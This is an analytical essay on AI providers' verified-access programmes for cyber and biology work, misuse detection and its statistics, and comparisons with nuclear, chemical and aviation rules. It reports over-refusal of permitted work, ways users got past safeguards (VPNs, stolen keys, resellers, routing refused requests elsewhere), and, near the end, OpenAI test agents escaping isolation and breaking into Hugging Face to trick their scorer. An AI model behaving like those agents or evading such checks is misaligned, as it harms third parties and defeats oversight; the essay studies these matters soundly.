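An AI company can enforce rules on use faster than most regulators, because it can screen every request to a hosted model before the user gets an answer. Some companies have used this control to block a whole category of requests by default, then lift some of the blocks for users they have vetted. Most experience with this approach so far comes from cybersecurity, though similar programmes exist in biology.

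### From usage policy to permission

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who sends requests to the company's models, including people who reach them through another firm's product. It bans some activities and adds requirements for uses that pose a higher risk to individuals. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or restrict or end their access. The company writes, interprets and changes these rules itself.

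An extortionist won't obey a contract, so companies back up their policies with classifiers that block forbidden requests or answers. But a classifier processes only text, which may not reveal whether the user is an extortionist or a member of a hospital's security team.

Anthropic at first blocked risky requests by default and exempted particular customers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Customers with a legitimate business need could use models without these blocks. Staff manually checked that each customer was a genuine organisation, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information.

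The blocks were fairly hard to beat. In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours each on average. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and may have been weaker. Harder blocks also make exemptions more attractive to steal, and Anthropic hired outside firms to watch for black-market sales of exempt customers' login keys.

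### The access-controls proposal

Also in May 2025, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed a general version of this system. Its main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone trying to help a virus evade the immune system.

Under the proposal, a provider would work with experts to group sensitive topics by field and risk, then set a credential for each group. In pathogen biology, anyone could ask about the basics. Gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If an answer fell into a restricted group, the system would check the user's credentials before releasing it. When the classifier was unsure, the system could log the exchange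 and review the answer before releasing it, instead of refusing.

Such a system could fix two errors. Models refuse some legitimate requests, and verification would give those users access. Models also answer some requests they shouldn't, because an attacker can split a dangerous question into many ordinary-looking ones. Refusing these questions by default would make this much harder, but honest users would have to verify themselves to get answers they now get freely.

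Wybitul considers the first change a strict improvement because users who would have been refused anyway can now choose to verify. For the second, he estimates that even a crude system that restricted every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5 percent that an existing classifier system wrongly refuses.

Both figures are averages over all users, so they don't show which users are wrongly refused most often. If biologists sent 1 percent of all queries and received all of those wrongful refusals, the model would wrongly refuse half of their queries. The argument about refusals also assumes that the provider's default blocks stay the same. Once a provider has a verification programme, it has less reason to keep its blocks narrow, because it can tell anyone who complains to apply for access.

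In the most original part of the proposal, a developer would move knowledge of each sensitive topic into a separate module inside the model, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever that module switched on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had yet tested this for access control, and the proposal suggested classifiers as the more practical option.

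### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing and had expanded the group to about 200 organisations by June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new partners included power, healthcare and communications companies, and that Anthropic declined to name them.

Early results supported giving defenders access. Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. According to Anthropic, 90.6 percent were real flaws and 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them, so more than a third of the checked warnings were wrong or exaggerated.

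A list of hand-picked partners can't easily include every small hospital or volunteer programmer who needs to check code. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said it would offer similar capabilities to many more organisations through its Cyber Verification Program, which it had started in April. It did so on 6 October.

### Three tiers of cyber access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Ordinary users can still review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. For more sensitive work, they must apply for one of three tiers, whose conditions are listed on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

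| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
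| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

All three tiers include recent Claude Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone can therefore apply to use the successors to a model that Anthropic judged in April to be too dangerous for general release.

Applicants must attest that they have certain security controls, because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions. The controls for Defense Access are multi-factor login and replacing API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Stricter login rules start on 15 December 2026. The upper tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

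To look for misuse, Anthropic normally keeps data on what approved customers do. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its top models can keep that exemption for internal work.

Every tier prohibits some activities, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), shows that the older, single-tier version also prohibited command-and-control infrastructure, the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. The new public list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't mention it, perhaps because professional testers often need to imitate this part of an attack.

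Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which was already influencing the choice of trusted partners for new models. The applicant must prove that it has authority to test the systems in question and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, so operating a power grid isn't enough by itself. A European grid's testing team would have to accept a foreign government helping to decide how it could test its own network.

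### A testing firm applies

Suppose a company runs penetration tests, in which its staff try to break into a client's network with the client's permission. Claude keeps refusing to help them write exploits, so they need Red Team Access.

An administrator of the firm's account submits the application, with identity documents and the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm also has to prove that it does this work. A recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or a recent CVE credit would be enough. A CVE credit means that the public catalogue of software flaws lists the firm as the discoverer of one. It is probably weaker evidence of professional standing than it used to be, because even a novice can now find a critical flaw with AI, as Otto's experiment showed.

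If the firm has none of these, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a client reference, a redacted report or a contract document from the past 12 months. A criminal could meet some of these requirements with patience, but meeting all of them would take time and money.

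The firm could get Defense Access within days while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. It would receive Red Team Access after two weeks or more, but only for testing its own systems, code and products. It would need separate approval to test clients' networks, which is how it makes its money, and Anthropic aims to decide on that in about a week.

To get that approval, the firm describes the service and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review everything the client receives. The client can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers. If the firm starts client work before approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

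The administrator then sets up a separate workspace and adds the testers. A freelancer using a personal laptop wouldn't qualify. Every account administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users, and exceeding it suspends access in all the firm's workspaces. The limit won't affect a group of twelve, but a large consultancy would have to choose who gets access.

Anthropic now knows who the firm is, but it knows much less about any particular job. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The evidence list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, even though the tier covers only authorised tests. A dishonest employee could use the firm's access to attack a company that never hired it, with requests that might look the same as those for authorised tests.

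### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, two months before Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting its most capable model to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available to verified defenders. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme had two tiers by August.

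Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and accepts individuals. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. Red members can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

The two companies' positions have partly reversed since April. OpenAI doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members, so an independent researcher gets fewer blocks only on some older models, while Anthropic's lowest tier includes its most capable line of models.

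OpenAI has one extra requirement for individuals, who must have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. It also keeps the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them, and in its coding app the user must turn them on before making a request. This makes accidental use less likely.

The Leeds firm might find OpenAI's rules on client work simpler. Approved users can test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but they can't give clients access to Daybreak or build it into a product. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for those uses.

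### Verified access for biology

OpenAI's main biology programme has stricter rules about who may apply. OpenAI launched a specialised model in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Individuals can't apply on their own. A laboratory at a US university can apply through its lead scientist, and other organisations need a business agreement with OpenAI.

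According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised employee first verifies the organisation and describes its research and intended use. After the review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access for approved staff. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier offers stronger models for frontier biology and requires further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which makes sense if it knows less about Discovery users. Both tiers allow only internal work.

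Anthropic's programme is less developed. At the end of August, Anthropic said its Claude Fable models still blocked requests for professional work in biology and drug development, and that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was building with the US government. Until that programme grows, most professional biologists have to use Anthropic's less capable Opus models.

### Complaints about wrongful blocks

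Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that in April Claude Code refused to help a security tester find patterns in the new options of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. The tester applied to the Cyber Verification Program and received approval within days. Claude then wrote ransomware for him, although his approval didn't cover it.

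Helton therefore saw the classifier make both errors, blocking fairly ordinary work and failing to block something forbidden. He also thought the vetting was thin. One tester's experience can't establish how common these failures were, and Anthropic has since added tiers and asked for more evidence. But an unreliable classifier undermines the whole arrangement, because each tier's limits depend on it.

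In its September email, Anthropic offered approved users a form for contesting individual blocks by its safeguards. In its October rules, it still warned them to expect some refusals of allowed work. OpenAI gives a similar warning and lets users report blocks to its support staff.

Biologists had similar complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash in June when researchers learned that Fable 5 would send some questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules with help from experts, then retrained the classifier. Forkast reported that the system then diverted roughly 85 percent fewer harmless questions. This is a large improvement, but users can't work out how many harmless questions are still diverted without knowing the starting rate. The rate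 could have dropped from 10 percent to 1.5 percent, for example, or from 1 percent to 0.15 percent.

The remaining errors are partly deliberate. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that Anthropic keeps a safety margin that still blocks some low-risk questions. OpenAI made the same choice for biology, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A margin is reasonable when a mistake could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is harder to defend for Git settings.

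Some people can't get approval, and others lose it. OpenAI's cyber programme isn't available in every region. The company removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

Verification also reduces users' privacy. Techzine reported that an identity check on a consumer account could give Anthropic a scan of the user's identity document, a photo or video, and facial measurements. A researcher who doesn't want to share these may have to do without the restricted capabilities.

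Small organisations may also lack the money or staff to use these programmes. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people protecting essential services. The support could greatly help a local water company, but not anyone who fails the identity check or lives in an excluded region.

Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users later misuse their access. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is too strict, too loose or both.

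### Whether this is licensing

These programmes work much like licences. The company vets applicants, limits what they may do, sets conditions and can withdraw permission. Anthropic's requirements for testing firms are more specific than anything the White House has published about trusted partners.

Meeting Anthropic's requirements doesn't entitle anyone to approval. The company, not a legislature, sets the criteria and can change them. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. Both companies also earn money from the customers they approve. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations with full access to the cyber capabilities of its Astra model.

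Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. At OpenAI, support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is sensible because detailed explanations would help impostors. But an independent reviewer could examine the reasons in private, and neither company offers such a review.

The lack of an appeal matters most when a company acts on suspicion. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. Acting quickly was probably right given the possible harm, but an innocent researcher in the same position would have had no outside body to appeal to.

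No independent inspector checks the vetting either. OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its capabilities and safeguards, not to check whether the company had approved the right customers. Nobody seems to have published a test of these programmes using fictitious companies, like the ones the GAO used to test nuclear regulators.

A rejection also restricts an applicant less than the refusal of a state licence would. The Leeds firm could legally keep testing networks without Claude, using another company's model or an open-weight one. These alternatives reduce the harm of a mistaken rejection, but they are also available to criminals.

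## Whether misuse of a language model can be detected

A restriction on use works only if someone can see how the technology is used. Vetting helps with customers who apply for it, but most users of a language model never apply, and an approved customer can still misuse the model later. In both cases, the provider has to recognise misuse from the data passing through its servers.

### What a provider can observe

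The provider of a hosted model usually has the customer's email address and payment details, the IP address used for each login, and the time and volume of requests. It can also read the prompts, uploaded files and answers, unless a contract rules this out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company uses this material. Leads come from automated tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's classifiers.

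Account details can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes extortionists who stole AI login keys during break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone checking that account's name and payment record would have found a legitimate customer.

The text of a conversation can also look innocent. The same report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep chatting and believed everyone on the app was human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the charges nor the fraud was visible in any single exchange. Other companies' models handled the pictures and suggested replies for paid human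 helpers, so no provider saw the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that an attacker may use different models at different stages.

Intent is the hardest thing to observe, particularly in biology. Anthropic concedes that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Sometimes even the user doesn't know what the work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

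### Rare misuse among many users

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,200 are misusing it. A test catches 99 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. (All the rates and numbers of misusers in this example are invented.)

The test would correctly flag 1,188 people. It would also flag about 1.2 million honest users, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

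Suppose the provider applies the same test only to the 12 million users who make sensitive requests, such as asking for code that exploits a software flaw, and that all 1,200 misusers are among them. The test still catches 1,188, but false alarms fall to about 12,000, so about 9 percent of flags are correct.

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a misuser by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Among all users the odds start at about one to a million, so a flag raises them only to about one to a thousand. Among the sensitive users they start at about one to ten thousand and rise to about one to ten.

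A second check can improve the odds again. The last column of the table assumes a check that keeps 90 percent of the flagged misusers and clears 99 percent of the honest people.

| | All users | Sensitive requests only | Second check on those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1.2 billion | 12 million | About 13,200 |
| Misusers among them | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,188 |
| Misusers flagged | 1,188 | 1,188 | 1,069 |
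| Honest users flagged | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.1% | 9% | 90% |

These results depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If one classifier mistakes a penetration tester's requests for an attack, the next probably will too, because both read the same text. An employer's confirmation or a client's contract is evidence from outside that text. This difference is the best statistical argument for verification, and it holds even though verification alone can't establish what someone intends.

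How a provider should respond to a flag depends on how often flags are right. When 9 percent are right, banning every flagged user would shut out ten honest people for each misuser, which is hard to justify. Asking flagged users to verify themselves, or withholding one answer, would burden them much less. Human review also becomes practical if it is limited to the sensitive group. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the flags from all users would take about 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working for a year, while reviewing those from the sensitive group would take about 2,200 hours.

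The narrower test can catch only misusers who make sensitive requests, and the dating studio didn't need to make any. If a quarter of the 1,200 misusers made only ordinary-looking requests, screening would miss all 300 of them, however good the test was.

Anthropic encountered the base-rate problem when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It identified roughly 35 research efforts, and most were, or at least looked like, ordinary civilian science, even though the search was far narrower than the one in the invented example. Anthropic concludes that classifiers should guard the most dangerous biological content and that only trusted users should have access to advanced capabilities.

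### What providers have caught

Providers do catch serious operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one campaign run from Russia and another that appeared to come from Iran. The operators in Russia used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. They also produced fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

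The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its social media comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been going for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans. Both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian group evidently got access anyway.

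Russian influence operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT for paperwork, and operators who wrote their own would have been much harder to find. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them making campaign material with it. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), those reports exposed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their own security precautions.

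Chats are often only the start of an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a fake expert institute whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work. A provider that looked only at its own logs would have missed most of this.

Anthropic's September report covers bigger cyber operations. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group had automated so much of its work that when a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with the authorities where appropriate. But these operations already had victims by then, as in the 2025 extortion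 case.

None of these reports gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misuse the providers missed. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which may be because the stronger safeguards work or because the attackers on those models were better at avoiding detection.

The number of bans is also a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, while the 2025 edition lists 690,000 for a year earlier. Misuse probably didn't grow sixteenfold. The bans cover breaches of the company's terms and regional restrictions as well as harmful use, and one organisation can register thousands of accounts. When Anthropic studied malicious cyber activity over the year ending in March 2026, it had enough detail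 to assess only 832 banned accounts thoroughly.

There is also little public evidence about wrongful bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals in the second half of 2024. Figures repeated by the campaign site No AI Lockout put the totals a year later at 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. About 3 or 4 percent of appeals succeeded. This doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because many innocent people won't appeal and the company judges its own mistakes.

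Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns, but only after a backlash, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### How banned users come back

A banned user can often get another account. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutes, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

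The platform's developers sent traffic through American servers to hide its origin, used a service that kept no record of the content, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other companies affected. The developers returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partner services that stored no data.

Resellers make misuse harder to detect. They open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys, then sell access to anyone who pays. One such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider can't tell how many people are using such an account or what each of them wants.

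The largest known users of fraudulent accounts are AI companies that copy a stronger model by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. In a later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, banning one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts only moved the traffic to a second pool. Most criminals have far less money than these companies, but they can buy access from the resellers these companies use.

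Safeguards still have some effect. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. Diverting users to other models is useful as long as those models are clearly worse.

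### Open weights and the attackers no provider sees

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out an attack step by step and that developers originally built for authorised security testing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

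The NCSC's evidence is useful because it comes from the victims' side, whereas providers can report only misuse of their own services. However, the NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. This matters because resold access still runs through a provider's servers, where better detection could expose it, while a developer can't detect the use of an open model on an attacker's own computer.

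Once the weights are public, the developer can't see users' requests or close their accounts, and a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. Copying the weights removes nothing from the developer's files, so an inspector can't find a shortfall there, as they might in a plant's accounts when plutonium is missing. If someone breaks the licence terms, the developer will usually learn of it only when somebody else investigates the harm.

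This also makes it hard to judge how harmful open models are. A developer of open weights has no misuse statistics to publish, and the absence of threat reports doesn't show whether misuse is rare.

### Control at the host, the chip or the target

After an open model is released, a company that hosts it for users can still screen their requests, much as OpenAI does. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users pay such a host or rent hardware from a cloud company. If a customer rents a bare server and installs the model privately, the cloud company generally sees only how much hardware the customer uses and who pays.

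*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to control AI through computing hardware. Cloud companies' billing records can already be used for this. Companies could also check the identity of anyone who rents a lot of computing power, though a refused customer could split the work among several providers. In one line of research, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

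These tools are better suited to finding large training runs than harmful use. Running a model to write ransom notes takes much less computing power than training it, and to the cloud company it looks like any other customer's work. To learn more, the company would have to inspect what its customers run, and hospitals and banks would have good reason to resist that.

Chips could also count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. Even then, a counter would measure the amount of computing, not its purpose, so it could do little about an extortionist who needs only a small amount.

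Cyberattacks can also be detected or stopped at the target. The NCSC said that organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following established security practice, and that none of the weaknesses were new. Current attack frameworks are also easy to spot because they are noisy, although the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. Defence at the target works whichever model the attacker uses and whoever supplied it, so it is probably the most reliable of these responses to cyberattacks.

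It is also expensive, because every hospital and water company has to do it, and many don't yet have basic protections. Some harms don't involve a network that could be defended. Dating fraud targets lonely people, and the targets of the Iranian campaign included editors who received a plausible article from a journalist who didn't exist. For physical weapons, the equivalent defence is the responsibility of those who sell the materials. Chemical sellers, for example, have a duty to report suspicious transactions.

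### Monitoring and privacy

Better detection generally means keeping more data about more people. A provider has to store conversations and link them to notice that someone has split a dangerous task into twenty harmless questions. If the task is split among three companies, they have to share information about their customers to notice it. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, so these records can be more revealing than a list of purchases.

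False alarms also intrude on privacy. If staff read the conversations behind every flag in the first version of the invented example, they would read those of 1.2 million honest people to find 1,188 misusers. Screening only sensitive requests reduces the number of honest people affected to 12,000, so narrow screening has a privacy advantage as well as a practical one. But it concentrates the intrusion on people with legitimate work in security or biology.

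Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep their data, which a law firm or hospital might want for confidentiality. The chikungunya platform used the same arrangement to hide its requests. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires at least some data retention, as access for vetted cyber users usually does. An automated check that reads each exchange and then deletes it would protect privacy better, but it would miss misuse visible only across many conversations.

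Governments can demand data once it exists. Anthropic says American agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request the content of conversations, and national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. The company received between 0 and 99 letters, orders and directives in 2024, and it publishes this range a year late. The number was low, but it is weak evidence about the number in 2026.

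Monitoring also covers people who never chose to deal with the provider. Anthropic found that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those requests included surveillance footage of one tracked person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic regards this kind of insight as a benefit and writes that providers will gain visibility that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Such visibility may well help to expose a weapons programme, but it is also a good reason for outside limits on what a provider may look for, how long it keeps the results and whom it tells.

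Open models are attractive partly because people can use them without being monitored. A clinic that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to show its patients' records to anyone. But this also means that nobody outside the clinic can oversee how it uses the model, so a rule that restored oversight would tend to remove that privacy.

### An intrusion with no malicious customer

Nearly all of these methods are designed to detect a bad user. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyber skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and they were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

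According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

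No check on customers would have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI itself and its purpose was legitimate. Testing a model's ability to attack is a normal way to decide which safeguards it needs. A rule that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would also have come too late, because the harm happened before any release.

OpenAI could in principle see everything in this case, including the agents' written reasoning, but failed to notice the activity. The main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff worked out that their agents were responsible. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board,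 but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant that was.

A company can therefore have the data and still fail to detect misuse, even when it is watching its own experiment. OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning and tightened the isolation of its tests. Those measures should help, but they rely on the company to check itself.

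The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving beyond the Hugging Face break-in, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

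## What the comparison with nuclear, chemical and aviation rules shows

None of the older regimes controls use alone. Chemical law depends on the holder's purpose, but it also lists substances and sets declaration thresholds by weight. Nuclear law limits what a licence holder may do with radioactive material, but it also covers the plant and the control-room staff. Aviation law comes closest. A private owner, a charter company and an airline can fly the same jet under different rules, but the FAA must first approve its design.

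Europe's drone rules also require closer scrutiny of a drone's design when the flight is more dangerous, so aviation is a poor precedent for regulating only the use of AI.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it controls | Who holds the main duties | What inspectors can measure | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Purpose, listed chemicals, quantities | Governments, and companies under national law | Stocks, purchases, output, samples | An authority withdraws a licence or seizes the chemicals |
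| Nuclear | Purpose, material, plants, staff | Licence holders, and governments under IAEA inspection | Weight of material, seals, state of the plant | The regulator suspends a licence or shuts a plant |
| Aviation | Designs, factories, aircraft, airlines, crews, type of flight | Manufacturers, operators, pilots | Condition of aircraft, flight data, training records | The regulator suspends a certificate or grounds a fleet |
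| Hosted language model | Users, requests, high-risk uses, some model risks | Developers, providers, deployers | Accounts, requests, answers, test results | The provider closes an account or switches off the model |
| Open-weight language model | High-risk uses, some model risks, licence terms | Developers before release, deployers and users after it | Test results, and little else unless a host runs the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

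Permission to use a hosted model is easy to withdraw. Anthropic complied with the June order by turning off access on servers it controlled, whereas grounding the 737 MAX meant stopping aircraft that airlines around the world already owned. The June order led to an 18-day shutdown, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

Language model use is harder to measure than chemical use. A chemical inspector can infer something about purpose from weight, because a small ink maker has no use for forty tonnes of thiodiglycol. A language model's output has no comparable quantity, since a single working exploit may be all an extortionist needs. Volume can help detect a few kinds of misuse, such as copying a model by training on its answers. But the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of this averaged only about 670 exchanges per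 account, which looks suspicious only to someone who has linked the accounts.

### Free copies and scarce chips

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others need and can't get elsewhere. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, but the essay argues that AI has no equivalent input. People can copy software and technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies make money by distributing their models widely.

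The essay also objects that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. This is a good argument against a single limit that no country may exceed, but a weaker one against controls that tighten in steps, as the drone rules do.

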